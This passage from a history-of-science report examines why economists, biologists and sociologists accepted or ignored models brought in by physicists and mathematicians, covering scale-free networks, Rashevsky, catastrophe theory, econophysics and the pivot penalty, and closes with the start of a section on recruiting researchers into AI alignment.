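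Sociologists also care about what makes one network differ from another. Borgatti and colleagues give the example of two neighbourhoods that faced absorption by the city of Boston. Granovetter argued that one resisted successfully because its more diffuse network made organising easier. A law that holds for all networks cannot explain why their outcomes differed.

Different aims explain well why sociologists had limited use for the physicists' models, but they hardly justify overlooking Price, who had asked the same question as Barabási and Albert and given almost the same answer.

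### Are most networks scale-free?

Physicists call a network scale-free if the distribution of links among its nodes follows a power law. After 1999 they reported this pattern in the internet, in cells and in scientific collaborations, and many came to regard it as universal. Most based these reports on roughly straight lines on logarithmic plots.

Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, applied the stricter tests that Clauset had helped to develop to 928 networks. Many of these gave several sets of numbers to test. A network of web pages, for example, has incoming links, outgoing links and totals. They therefore graded the evidence:

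| Evidence for a power law | All networks | Social | Technological |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 50% | 8% |
| Indirect: no rival distribution fits better | 46% | 41% | 90% |
| Direct: the test does not reject a power law | 29% | 48% | 42% |
| Strong: both of these, at least 50 nodes in the tail, and a tail exponent between 1 and 2 | 10% | 0% | 28% |
| Strongest: the same in nearly every set of numbers | 4% | 0% | 1% |

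The categories overlap, and every category except the strongest requires only half of a network's sets of numbers to meet its criteria. A lognormal distribution fitted at least as well as a power law in 88 per cent of networks. Fungal networks, which grow across a surface and were unlikely to have large hubs, made up 28 per cent of the collection. Excluding them raises the share of networks with the strongest evidence only from 4 to 5 per cent.

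An early version of the paper caused an uproar in January 2018. Barabási (2018) replied in *Love is All You Need* that it failed both conceptually and technically. His main argument, repeated in his 2025 account, is that nobody should expect a pure power law, because real networks also lose nodes and links, and old nodes stop attracting new links. The theory predicts that these processes bend the curve, so a test for a perfectly straight line is bound to reject it.

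Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, made this idea precise. They required only that the share of nodes with more than $k$ links have the form

$$\ell(k)\,k^{-\alpha}$$

where $\ell(k)$ is a factor that changes very slowly when $k$ is large, such as a logarithm. By this definition, 49 per cent of the undirected networks they examined were scale-free. But the definition has two drawbacks. It concerns what happens as $k$ grows without limit, so, as they acknowledge, no test on finite data can refute it. They also accepted tail exponents of up to 4, a limit they call arbitrary. The most striking theoretical results, such as the near-immunity to random failures, require an exponent below 2.

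Other critics questioned the grading. *Problems with classification, hypothesis testing, and estimator convergence* (2020) points out that if every network had two layers and only one of the two was scale-free, changing the requirement from "at least half" to "more than half" would change the verdict on every network. The objection to the cut-offs is fair, but Broido and Clauset had already tried the most lenient rule, under which one suitable set of numbers is enough, and it raised the share in the top category to 18 per cent, still far from universal. Artico, Smolyarenko and colleagues (2020), in *How rare are power-law networks really?*, designed a test around the tail of Price's model and classified almost 65 per cent of their networks as having a power-law tail.

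Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, sees two camps behind these numbers. One uses "scale-free" to describe what a network would become if it kept growing by the same process forever, while the other uses it to describe the data. Holme also recalls that most network scientists had lost interest in the question before 2018, because they cared more about whether a network had large hubs than about the exact shape of the curve.

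The original claim that the same power law appears whatever the system has not held up. It is weakest for social networks, none of which showed strong evidence of a power law. Barabási's explanation also now has more alternatives. In 2025 he wrote that direct measurements of preferential attachment leave "little room for alternative explanations", but Hidalgo describes how protein networks can acquire preferential attachment as a by-product of gene duplication. Lynn, Holmes and Palmer showed in *Emergent scale-free networks* (2024) that a network can become scale-free even without growing, if links detach from random nodes and some reattach preferentially.

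Barabási has a stronger case when he argues that the effects of hubs don't depend on an exact power law. The formula for random failures contains only $\langle k\rangle$ and $\langle k^2\rangle$. For example, a network could have a lognormal distribution of links per node, with a mean of 4 links and a standard deviation of 1.5 in the natural logarithm of the number of links. It wouldn't be scale-free by anyone's definition, but about 97 per cent of its nodes would have to fail at random before it fell apart.

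## Two earlier cases: mathematical biophysics and catastrophe theory

In the 1930s the physicist Nicolas Rashevsky tried to give biology a theoretical branch modelled on theoretical physics. Forty years later, the mathematicians René Thom and Christopher Zeeman offered biologists and social scientists a general theory of sudden change. Both projects attracted attention and either money or publicity, but most of their intended audience then lost interest. Their host disciplines, outlets and supporters differed from those of econophysics, so they help test explanations based on physicists and economists alone.

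### Rashevsky's dividing droplets

Rashevsky earned a doctorate in Kiev in 1919, emigrated after fighting on the losing side of the Russian civil war, and by the mid-1920s was studying tiny droplets suspended in liquids for Westinghouse in Pittsburgh. Abraham (2004), in *Nicolas Rashevsky’s Mathematical Biophysics*, recounts that Rashevsky asked a biologist at a social occasion whether cells, like these droplets, divide when they get too big. The biologist answered that nobody knew or could know, because this was biology, and Rashevsky took this as a challenge.

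His basic model is a spherical drop of radius $r$ in a liquid that contains food at concentration $n_0$. Food enters through the surface at the rate $4\pi r^2 h(n_0 - n)$, where $n$ is the concentration inside and $h$ measures how easily food gets in. The drop turns food into more of its own material at the rate $\tfrac{4}{3}\pi r^3 q n$, where $q$ is the speed of the reaction. When the two rates balance,

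$$n = \frac{n_0}{1 + qr/3h}$$

As a drop grows, its volume increases faster than its surface, so a large drop is short of food. If the food concentration inside one drop is half that outside, the concentration inside a drop ten times as wide is only an eleventh of that outside.

Rashevsky argued that uneven concentrations also produce forces, and that in a large enough drop these overcome surface tension. A simplified version of the argument shows why there should be a critical size. Two equal drops have 26 per cent more surface than the single drop they came from, so surface tension opposes a split. Now suppose that every part of the drop produces a substance that has to diffuse out. The substance builds up in the middle and pushes outwards. The energy involved grows as $r^5$, and splitting the drop reduces it by 37 per cent. If the surface energy is $Ar^2$ and the energy from diffusion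 is $Br^5$, a split releases energy when

$$0.37\,Br^5 > 0.26\,Ar^2, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r^3 > 0.70\,\frac{A}{B}$$

Therefore, only large drops can divide. Rashevsky wanted to know whether an explanation of cell division "follows logically and mathematically from a well defined set of general principles", as Kjeldsen and Blomhøj (2013) quote him in *Developing Students’ Reflections on the Function and Status of Mathematical Modeling*.

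Rashevsky presented the theory to biologists at Cold Spring Harbor in July 1934. According to Evelyn Fox Keller's history *Making Sense of Life* (2002), the biologist Charles Davenport found the explanation satisfactory for a spherical cell but objected that most cells are not spheres. Rashevsky replied that mathematical sciences have to begin with simple cases. Lamm writes in *Theoreticians as Professional Outsiders* that Edwin B. Wilson, a Harvard mathematician, offered the meeting some axioms. The first was that "science need not be mathematical" and the second was that a mathematical subject need not be scientific.

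Rashevsky's reply to Davenport was partly reasonable, since a grid of two-coloured boxes resembles water even less than a sphere resembles a cell. But physicists could measure water's critical exponents and compare them with the grid's. Rashevsky had no comparable number and no argument that he could ignore a cell's shape.

The physiologist Ralph Lillie had also compared the cell to a suspended oil drop. He worked out what the comparison implied, then tested it by exposing sea urchin eggs to dilute seawater, cyanide and heat at different stages of division and counting how many burst. So biologists at the time didn't object to treating a cell as a drop of liquid, but they expected someone to test the idea.

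### The same equations with and without experiments

Rashevsky's work on nerves gives an even closer comparison. He supposed that an electric current $I$ raises the concentrations of two substances, one exciting ($e$) and one inhibiting ($i$):

$$\frac{de}{dt} = KI - k(e - e_0), \qquad \frac{di}{dt} = MI - m(i - i_0)$$

Here $e_0$ and $i_0$ are the resting levels, and the nerve fires when $e$ exceeds $i$. The exciting substance responds much faster because $k$ is much larger than $m$. A sudden current therefore makes the nerve fire, while a slowly rising current gives the inhibiting substance time to keep up. Real nerves behave this way.

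Rashevsky published this in 1933. Three years later the physiologist A. V. Hill published a theory that Bernard Katz, another physiologist, considered fundamentally much the same, though Katz noted that Hill had added an extensive experimental study of its predictions. Rashevsky had compared some of his calculated values with other people's measurements, but he told psychologists in 1936 that mathematical biophysics was interesting partly for its "internal logical consistency and beauty". Hill also had a Nobel Prize and had spent his career among physiologists, so the experiments can't fully explain why people received the two theories differently.

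### A school with its own journal

Westinghouse laid Rashevsky off in March 1934, and he moved to the University of Chicago the next month with Rockefeller money. His main patron was Warren Weaver, who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences programme and later wrote the essay on organized complexity. Weaver asked other scientists for their opinions of Rashevsky from the start. W. J. V. Osterhout, a physiologist, thought him "so ignorant of biology that he falls into frequent error" but wanted to encourage him, provided he worked with a competent biologist. The biochemist Kaj Linderstrøm-Lang complained that when the theory could be developed in several ways, Rashevsky increasingly chose the way with the simplest mathematics. He also found Rashevsky vague about the force supposedly acting in the droplet alongside osmotic pressure.

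Anton Carlson, chairman of the physiology department at Chicago, invited Rashevsky to join but soon threw him out for doing no experiments. In one version of the story, Carlson asked to see his apparatus and Rashevsky answered, "What apparatus? I am a mathematical biologist".

By the late 1930s Rashevsky had students who needed somewhere to publish their papers. The editor of the journal *Growth* praised some of the papers but thought very few of his subscribers would appreciate them. In 1939 Rashevsky founded the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biophysics*, at first as a supplement to a psychology journal. He edited it himself and published his own papers there without peer review. Alvin Weinberg, one of the students, thought Rashevsky had little choice, because biologists understood the models so poorly that papers often had to appear in the *Bulletin* or not at all.

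The journal also let him avoid criticism that might have helped. Weaver disliked his habit of writing many very short papers full of references to one another. Between 1939 and 1945 these covered cancer, the flight of birds, the locomotion of snakes, visual aesthetics, social classes and the sizes of cities. Weinberg later said that he worked on too many subjects to test any one model decisively.

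Some of the students made more effort to learn biology. Alston Householder, a mathematician, studied histology and neurology. In 1938 Weaver was keen to pay for Householder's training, although he opposed any further special help for Rashevsky.

### The loss of funding, and what lasted

The Rockefeller Foundation's last grant, of $7,500, expired in 1952. Weaver explained that the foundation supported the early, adventurous stages of research and that others were now paying. Then the university cut Rashevsky's group from seven full-time members to three. Eight scholars, including the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, protested in *Science* in 1956.

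It isn't clear whether the cuts reflected a judgment of the science. The university had a large deficit. Rashevsky's student Robert Rosen recalled that the administration wanted to get rid of several members accused of communist sympathies and punished Rashevsky for refusing. Keller suggests instead that the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953 made Rashevsky's approach look obsolete. These explanations are compatible, and because all three events happened within about two years, their effects are hard to separate. Rashevsky rebuilt the group but resigned in 1964 in a dispute over his successor. The university eventually appointed Jack Cowan, who thirty years later complained of hype at the Santa Fe Institute.

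The droplet theory did not become part of biology, and Abraham found that some mathematical biologists still regard Rashevsky's research with disdain. But his *Bulletin* survives under a slightly different name, and colleagues founded the Society for Mathematical Biology in his memory. He started the world's first doctoral programme in the subject in 1947, according to *To understand life, throw away the matter and keep the underlying organization*.

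The journal published at least two papers of lasting importance by other people. In 1943 McCulloch and Walter Pitts published their model of the brain as a network of simple on-off units, an ancestor of today's artificial neural networks. Hoffmann (2013), in *The Dawn of Mathematical Biology*, considers Rashevsky's pioneering work vital to that model. In 1951 Ray Solomonoff and Anatol Rapoport showed that a random network suddenly becomes largely connected once its nodes have more than about one link each, several years before the mathematicians who usually get the credit.

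Rashevsky also had at least one good idea that few people noticed. In *An Approach to the Mathematical Biophysics of Biological Self-Regulation* (1940), he showed that diffusion can give a perfectly spherical cell two different ends if the cell's permeability to a substance depends on how much of that substance is present. If someone cuts the cell in two, a similar pattern reappears. Shalizi writes in *Why Oh Why Can't We Have Better Econophysics?* that Rashevsky anticipated Alan Turing's famous 1952 theory of how chemicals form patterns.

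### Thom's cusp

Catastrophe theory began with a theorem. Thom, a French topologist and Fields medalist, wanted to understand how forms arise, above all in embryos, and published a book on the subject in 1972. He considered systems that settle at the bottom of a valley in a smooth landscape. A few outside conditions, called controls, determine the landscape's shape. As they change, a valley can disappear, and the system then drops into another one. Thom's result was that with up to four controls, this can typically happen in only seven basic ways, however many variables the system has.

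With two controls, $a$ and $b$, the most important case is the cusp. Its landscape $V$ and resting points are

$$V(x) = \frac{x^4}{4} - \frac{a x^2}{2} - bx, \qquad x^3 - ax = b$$

where $x$ is the state of the system. If $a$ is $-3$, there is one valley, and $x$ changes smoothly as $b$ does. If $a$ is 3, there are two valleys whenever $b$ lies between $-2$ and 2. Suppose the system starts in the left-hand valley and $b$ slowly rises. The state creeps up to $x = -1$. When $b$ reaches 2 the valley vanishes, and $x$ jumps to 2. Lowering $b$ slightly doesn't undo the jump. The system stays in the right-hand valley until $b$ has fallen all the way to $-2$, and then it jumps back to $x = -2$. Bouchaud's restaurant, which could not win its customers back by undoing a small price rise, behaves in much the same way.

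### Zeeman's stock market

Zeeman, a British topologist, applied the cusp to subjects from heartbeats to aggression in dogs. In a 1974 article in the *Journal of Mathematical Economics* he used it to explain stock market crashes. The state $x$ is how fast the market index is rising or falling. One control, $b$, is the demand for shares from fundamentalists, who buy when they think shares are cheap. The other, $a$, is the market share of chartists, who follow trends.

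When there are few chartists, a fall in demand slows the market gradually. But a rising market attracts chartists, and their buying keeps it rising after the fundamentalists have started to sell. Demand from fundamentalists can then shrink for some time with little visible effect, until the market crosses the edge of the cusp and the index abruptly starts to fall. The fall drives chartists out, which lowers $a$ again, so the recovery can be smooth. The model explains why crashes are faster than recoveries, but Zeeman did not fit it to any prices.

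He and four colleagues did use data in a 1976 study of disturbances at Gartree prison in England. Their control variables were the prisoners' tension and alienation. Neither is easy to measure, so the researchers relied on indirect indicators from the prison's records.

### Zahler and Sussmann's critique

Newspapers had by then compared catastrophe theory to the invention of calculus. In 1977 the mathematicians Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked the applications in *Nature*, and a much longer version followed in the philosophy journal *Synthese*. They had no quarrel with Thom's theorem. Their main objections were to what people did with it:

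- The theorem covers systems that move downhill in some landscape. Nobody had shown that markets or prisoners do this, and a system that can go round in cycles forever does not.
- It describes the cusp only up to a smooth stretching of the axes, and only near one point. It therefore can't tell anyone when a crash will come or whether prices will fall by 5 per cent or 50.
- Some applications put numbers on quantities such as alienation or a dog's rage without a sound way to measure them.
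- Many simpler models also produce jumps, so a jump is little evidence for a cusp.

The first two objections are very strong against Zeeman's social models. He invoked a theorem without checking that its conditions held, much as econophysicists later invoked universality. The objections are weaker against catastrophe theory in general. Light obeys a principle of the kind Thom required, and physicists such as Michael Berry successfully used Thom's classification to explain the bright lines where rays bunch together, as on the floor of a swimming pool.

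### Did economists discard too much?

The economist J. Barkley Rosser argued in 2007 that economists had gone too far in rejecting catastrophe theory. He described its history as an intellectual bubble followed by an excessive crash. He accepted many of the criticisms of particular models but thought that economists then avoided the method even where it fitted.

One of his better examples is a 1979 paper by Hal Varian, which starts from Nicholas Kaldor's theory of business cycles. Varian added the assumption that people save more after a large loss of wealth, and showed that this produced a cusp. In the resulting model, the economy recovers quickly from a small shock but can get stuck in a depression after a big one. Because Varian derived the cusp from assumptions about saving and investment, economists could dispute those assumptions in the usual way.

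Zeeman's model also looks better now than it did in the 1970s. Many economists disliked it then because it included chartists, whose expectations were not rational, but markets with fundamentalists and chartists later became a standard subject of research. Statisticians also found ways to estimate a cusp from noisy data. In 2009 Jozef Baruník and Miloslav Vosvrda reported that a cusp explained the American stock market crash of 1987 better than rival models did, but not the fall after the attacks of 11 September 2001. This makes sense if the first crash came from inside the market and the second from outside. But two crashes are a small sample, and fitting a model to a past crash is much easier than predicting one. Rosser is right that economists dropped a usable tool, though it's harder to show that they missed any important discovery by doing so.

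### Evidence, venues and allies

Rashevsky retreated into a journal that he edited, while Zeeman published his articles on markets and prisons in economics and psychology journals. Most researchers in the host fields dropped both men's models. Publishing in host journals may be necessary for acceptance, but it was not enough for Zeeman. The best-known attack on him came from two fellow mathematicians, so prejudice against outsiders is not a good explanation for the rejection of his work.

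Having allies in the host field also gives mixed results. Lillie and the geneticist Sewall Wright reportedly helped bring Rashevsky to Chicago, but he went on working almost entirely without experimenters. Lamm describes a more productive alliance. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow noticed that a machine tracking a target can overcorrect and swing ever more widely around it. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether people ever do the same. He supplied a fact their theory needed, which was that some patients' hands swing this way when they reach for a glass. But John von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing machines also had a lasting influence, and he worked on it without a biologist.

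The best predictor of acceptance in these cases is whether someone derived a result from the facts of the host field and then checked it. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, both trained in the physical sciences, simplified as boldly as Rashevsky. Volterra treated meetings between predators and prey like collisions between gas molecules. But his equations implied that less fishing should favour predators, and records from Adriatic fish markets showed that the share of sharks and other predators had risen when the First World War interrupted fishing.

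The cusp gained acceptance among ecologists in this way. In 1978 the mathematician Donald Ludwig, with Dixon Jones and the ecologist C. S. Holling, studied the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that strips Canadian forests every few decades. They wrote equations for how fast the budworm breeds, how much foliage it needs and how many budworms birds can eat, and these equations contain a cusp. As the trees grow, the budworm population stays low until the birds can no longer keep up, and then grows explosively. The model became a standard example in textbooks of mathematical biology.

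## Why host fields rejected or ignored the work

The table compares the main cases on the five signs of acceptance. It includes sociophysics, in which physicists model voting, strikes and other group behaviour with tools such as the Ising model. A dash means there is no good evidence either way.

| Case | Host journals | Host citations | Host teaching | Host hiring | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
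| Cubic law of returns | Rarely | Some | Mostly in physics | – | Use fat tails, not the exact exponent |
| Price impact | Yes, mainly in finance | Some | – | – | Yes |
| Noise in correlations | – | Praise even from critics | – | – | Yes |
| Random exchange of money | Rarely | Mostly critical | Mostly in physics | – | – |
| Crash prediction | – | Disputed | – | – | Mixed results |
| Agent-based economics | Yes, increasingly | Some | – | – | Central banks, beside older models |
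| Network science | Yes | Yes | – | A few, such as Watts | Biologists and epidemiologists |
| Galam's sociophysics | Yes, from 1982 | Very few | One master's course | One post | – |
| Criticality in the brain | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Metabolic scaling | Yes | Yes, many critical | – | – | – |
| Rashevsky's biophysics | Mostly his own | Few | His own doctoral programme | Briefly | – |
| Catastrophe theory | Yes | Many, then few | The budworm model | – | – |

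Teaching and hiring are the hardest signs to check. Econophysics courses mostly stayed in physics departments, such as the Leiden course that *International Centre for Social Complexity, Econophysics & Sociophysics Studies* (2018) dates to 2011. As late as 2021, *Development of Econophysics* described regular collaboration between natural and social scientists as rare and reported no known separate departments or centres for it. *Introduction to Statistical Physics outside Physics*, by the physicist Stauffer, gives one exception. Moshe Levy, a doctoral student in physics, became a professor of economics, though his father and co-author was already one.

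### Repetition, weak statistics and large claims

Critics complained that physicists repeated known results, and they were right about the cubic law, the exponential distribution of money and preferential attachment. Stauffer conceded that he and his colleagues might not know the pioneering papers. The economist George Stigler had simulated a market in 1964, and in 1971 Thomas Schelling published a model of segregated neighbourhoods that closely resembles a version of the Ising model. Stauffer took the complaint as a good sign, reasoning that if economists insist they did something first, they must think it matters. But economists can care about a question and still have no use for work that repeats the answer.

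Whether work repeats earlier findings can't decide its reception, though. Barabási and Albert became famous for preferential attachment although Simon and Price had published it decades earlier, and funds use the square-root formula regardless of who measured it first. Rashevsky's droplet model and Zeeman's stock market model were original, but most of their intended readers abandoned them.

Weak statistics did more damage, but usually later. Better tests undermined the $1/f$ spectrum of extinctions and the claim that most networks are scale-free after both ideas had spread. Economists had little use for the cubic law, despite its having some of the best data in the social sciences, yet Arthur presented El Farol at the American Economic Association with no data behind it. *Why Oh Why Can't We Have Better Econophysics?* argues, however, that a huge amount of good data will usually rescue a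 researcher from sloppy methods. This may be why econophysics held up best in finance.

Large claims seem to affect the tone of a rejection more than its likelihood. They attract critics such as Horgan, or Zahler and Sussmann, who would probably have ignored a modest paper. Exaggeration was common in these cases, above all in Bak's book and the early statements from Santa Fe. But economists also rejected Drăgulescu and Yakovenko's model, though the two were careful to say that it suited a closed community of gamblers. Barabási and Albert made a claim about networks in general that has not held up, and their field still flourished.

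### Closed hosts and rewards at home

Parts of economics are hard to enter. Baccini and Debernardi (2026), in *Self-referentiality and asymmetric knowledge flows between journals. The case of economics*, sorted 707 journals into 34 groups and followed their references in three periods between 2006 and 2021. The share of all references that went to economics journals fell from 60 to 54 per cent. But it was above 80 per cent in two groups, finance and a core of 33 journals that includes the top five, and in the core it rose after the financial crisis. The core also drew less on each of the other groups than that group drew on the core, so economists in less prestigious specialities faced a milder version of the physicists' problem.

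Yet econophysics did best in finance, one of the two most closed groups, because trading firms can use a formula whether or not a journal has published it. Psychologists also changed how economists think about decisions, despite the closed journals. Sociologists cite other fields more readily but had very similar complaints about physicists, which closed journals can't explain. The insularity of economics made entry harder for everyone, but it explains little about why some migrants were accepted and others weren't.

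Rewards from the home field better explain the case of econophysics, since physicists had their own journals and jobs and no pressing need to persuade economists. Rashevsky's *Bulletin* similarly gave his students a place to publish, so they had less need to persuade biologists.

Serge Galam, one of the founders of sociophysics, is a good test of this explanation because at first he had no such rewards. Galam (2022), in *Physicists, Non Physical Topics, and Interdisciplinarity*, recalls writing a paper on strikes with two colleagues at Tel Aviv University in the late 1970s. The head of the physics department considered the typescript a threat to the department's reputation and confiscated it. After getting it back, they sent it to the *Journal of Mathematical Sociology*, which published it in 1982 after several rounds of constructive refereeing. Galam published a second paper in 1986, in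 a psychology journal, but both papers got almost no response. He then found an ally in the social psychologist Serge Moscovici, and between 1991 and 1995 they published three papers on group decisions in the *European Journal of Social Psychology*, which got only a limited response.

Galam met hostility in his home field, but he had fair referees in the host fields and a well-known co-author from one of them. Social scientists still mostly ignored the work, so he gave up on reaching them and turned to *Physica A*, where Stauffer and Stanley were editors. This is Galam's own recollection, and perhaps the papers were not very useful to psychologists. Still, it suggests that rewards in the home field better explain why migrants stopped trying to reach researchers in host fields than why those researchers ignored the migrants who did try. Network scientists were also well rewarded in physics,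 yet biologists adopted their tools.

### The same people, different receptions

Galam, Rashevsky and the Boston group differed in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate a cause. It is more informative to compare works by the same person that were received differently, because the person's training, reputation and host field stayed roughly the same.

Gopikrishnan, Plerou and Stanley are the clearest example. Few economists took notice when they reported the cubic law in physics journals, but in 2006 they and Gabaix published an explanation of it in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. The result was even less new by then, and the journal was no less selective. But unlike the earlier papers, this one addressed an economic puzzle and gave funds reasons for their trades. Gabaix's name and contacts may have helped too.

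Econophysicists succeeded with price impact but not with models of income, even though some of them worked on both. Bouchaud worked on price impact, on models of wealth and, in 1996, on the curve that was supposed to predict crashes, but only price impact became a standard tool. Traders could check it against their next orders, whereas a model of random exchange gives neither a fund nor a finance ministry anything it can check soon. Yee's distinction also fits, because the money model imports a mechanism from physics and leaves out production, while a trader can use the square-root law without believing any physics. Academic economists were less enthusiastic about price impact than traders were, for a similar reason: the physicists' mechanical account leaves out the information that trades carry.

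Newman had read the sociologists and cited them in his work on networks, so the physicists and biologists who took up betweenness knew where it came from. Barabási and Albert did not start from Price, which led to a long quarrel over priority. But preferential attachment spread about as widely as betweenness, so Newman's reading had more effect on whether physics and sociology could build on each other than on how popular the ideas became. The spread of betweenness was also partly a success in the opposite direction, since physicists were accepting an idea from sociologists.

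These contrasts suggest that host fields rejected models mainly because the models left out what the field thought essential to a question its researchers were asking. Host fields' resistance to outsiders and the rewards migrants received in their home fields are less likely to be the main cause, since neither changed much between the failures and the successes. Volterra left out nearly everything about fish, but his equations addressed why sharks had become more common in the catch. Rashevsky's sphere was no cruder, but it did not address anything a biologist could measure.

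### Why physicists moved at all

Shalizi offers what he presents as a semi-informed guess about why so many physicists did this work when it was so often a poor fit. Physics departments had long produced far more PhDs than there were professorships. Physicists could move to a less crowded subject, but retraining from the beginning is painful. It is much easier to decide that the other subject needs exactly the skills one already has, particularly when those skills are new and exciting. If the first people to move don't know the subject well enough to notice that they are failing, others will follow them.

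Galam's memoir supports the part about jobs. He recalls that around 1980 young physicists held most of the permanent posts and were far from retirement, while hundreds of people were earning PhDs on the renormalization group. In 1982 he published a note called "Physicists' misery", and he hoped his unemployed colleagues would take physics into every other field.

Shalizi points to the stock market boom to explain why physicists chose economics rather than, say, ecology. On the server where physicists post their papers, the number of abstracts containing the word "market" rose from 25 in 1998 to 108 in 2001, fell to 79 in 2004, and recovered to 124 in 2006. The initial rise and fall looks like the dot-com bubble with a short delay, but the evidence is weak because the count later recovered and the server was growing throughout. Shalizi also mentions that banks were hiring physicists in large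 numbers, but considers this less important.

Scientists who enter a new field with a finished set of methods will look for problems that suit those methods, as physicists did with the minority game. These need not be the problems that researchers in the host field want to solve, which may help explain why the work fitted poorly there.

### The pivot penalty

The cases above are a handful of stories, but there is also evidence from millions of papers. Hill, Yin and colleagues, in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, published in *Nature* in 2025, measured how the impact of a paper depends on its distance from its author's earlier work. They used 37 million papers from 1970 to 2020, by researchers with at least five works each, and 1.8 million patents. For each paper they counted how often it cites each journal, and compared these counts, $\mathbf{q}$, with the counts $\mathbf{p}$ for the author's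 papers of the previous three years:

$$\text{pivot size} = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{q}}{|\mathbf{p}|\,|\mathbf{q}|}$$

Suppose a physicist's recent papers cite a physics journal 40 times and a statistics journal 30 times. The physicist's next paper cites the statistics journal three times and an economics journal four times. The pivot size is $1 - 90/(50 \times 5) = 0.64$. It would be 0 if the new paper cited only the old journals, in the old proportions, and 1 if it cited none of them.

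A paper counts as a hit if it is among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year. Hits become rarer as pivots get larger. Moving to a new broad field, of which there are 22, raises the average pivot size from about 0.5 to 0.7, and this goes with a fall in the hit rate of about two percentage points, or roughly 40 per cent. Hill and colleagues found a negative relationship in 93.5 per cent of 153 narrower fields. The exceptions contain 0.18 per cent of the papers. The largest three are branches of computer science, where each year's conference proceedings count as a new journal, which makes ordinary papers look like pivots.

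The penalty also appears when each researcher's papers are compared with that person's other papers, so a tendency for weaker researchers to move would not fully explain it. Hill and colleagues also studied researchers who had repeatedly cited a paper that was later retracted. Compared with similar researchers, these people moved further from their earlier work, and their impact fell. Part of that fall could come from losing the foundation of their earlier work rather than from the move. Papers by large teams or with new co-authors did better on average, but the penalty remained within both groups.

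The measure fits econophysics imperfectly. A physicist who writes about share prices but cites mainly physics journals has hardly pivoted by this definition, although economists complained about exactly this behaviour. After three years of such papers, econophysics counts as the author's earlier work, so further papers no longer register as a pivot. The study is therefore more informative about first steps into a field than about settled migrants. Because it counts citations from anyone, it also can't separate acceptance in the host field from popularity in the migrants' original field. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier version, raised other possible explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in journal preferences.

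Differences in citation habits between fields can also distort studies of this kind. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* describes a comparison of Dutch physics programmes. Programmes that published more outside physics had fewer citations, but the gap narrowed with relative measures of impact. Hill and colleagues largely avoid this problem by comparing papers within the same field and year.

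People who change fields face a smaller penalty even before they have a reputation to lose. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied 171,347 applications for doctoral places at one American university. An average-sized change of field lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points from a base of 15 percent, about as much as a slightly worse undergraduate grade. Those who changed fields and were admitted took longer to finish, but had similar publications and citations. A recommendation from someone in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of the admission penalty, though this result was not statistically significant on the main measure. Many of these moves were between much closer fields than physics and economics, and a move from physics to astronomy was typical of the larger ones.

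Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, found something that seems to contradict this. They measured the distance between the fields where a biomedical paper's authors had published before and the journal where the paper appeared. Papers with the greatest distance were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be among the 10 per cent most cited in their year, and the pattern was even stronger in physics.

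The two results can both be true. Shi and Evans counted only papers that a distant journal had accepted, which excluded failed attempts, while Hill and colleagues counted large pivots wherever they were published. Together, the results suggest that most moves to distant fields do badly and that the few that convince the host field's referees do very well. The Boston group's two versions of the cubic law fit this pattern. Galam's and Zeeman's papers do not, because host journals published them but few people in the host fields used them.

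### What the comparison can't settle

This report includes most of its cases because they struggled, which is a serious weakness. Suppose that 80 of 100 migrations fail, and that migrants exaggerate in 60 per cent of both the failures and the successes. Someone who studies ten of the failures will find exaggeration in about six and may well blame it, although it made no difference. The physicists whom Harman and Dietrich credit with stimulating molecular biology may have been just as ignorant and boastful at first as the econophysicists. A proper test would select cases in advance, by a rule that ignores how they turned out, and then compare the failures with the successes.

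There are also too few cases. Six explanations that each either apply or don't can combine in 64 ways, but the table has only 12 rows, and several involve the same people. We also can't rerun history. Traders might have learned about fat tails from the crash of 1987 without any physicists, and economists might have ignored the cubic law even if the 1998 paper had cited every forerunner.

Whether a field seems to have been accepted also depends on when it is judged. Catastrophe theory looked like a triumph in 1976 and an embarrassment soon afterwards. Agent-based economics looked marginal in 2006, but the *Journal of Economic Literature* published a long survey of it in 2025. Stauffer wanted to measure acceptance in decades. His example was a 1976 suggestion that chemists study liquids that set into gels and look for the critical exponents of percolation, the theory of how random links join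 into a connected whole. Chemists took more than ten years to adopt the suggestion widely, even though a chemist had invented the theory in 1941 to explain gels.

The plea for patience was fair in the early 2000s, but it is weaker now. Financial economics began in the 1960s and, according to *Econophysics*, established its main results in less than two decades. The field of econophysics has had three decades since it got its name. But economists took about sixty years to use Bachelier's thesis.

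## What the cases imply for recruiting into AI alignment

Alignment researchers look for ways to build AI systems that do what people intend, without harmful side effects, and that stay under human control. Their work includes experiments on how models behave and what happens inside them, and mathematics about what training can guarantee.

Alignment researchers receive migrants from physics, mathematics, economics and neuroscience, but they are themselves migrants to machine learning, the much larger discipline whose engineers build the models. They brought their own funders and venues, such as the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post and discuss work without formal review. A physicist who moves into alignment may therefore have to convince both alignment researchers and the engineers who decide how a company trains its next model. Like the trading firms that took up the square-root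 law, these engineers can use any method that works.

### Routes in

The summer fellowship of Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS) is the closest thing to a deliberately organised migration. For three months it pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and economics with mentors in AI safety. After its first fellowship, in 2022, PIBBSS acknowledged the worry that people from such distant fields might be less likely to commit to alignment long term.

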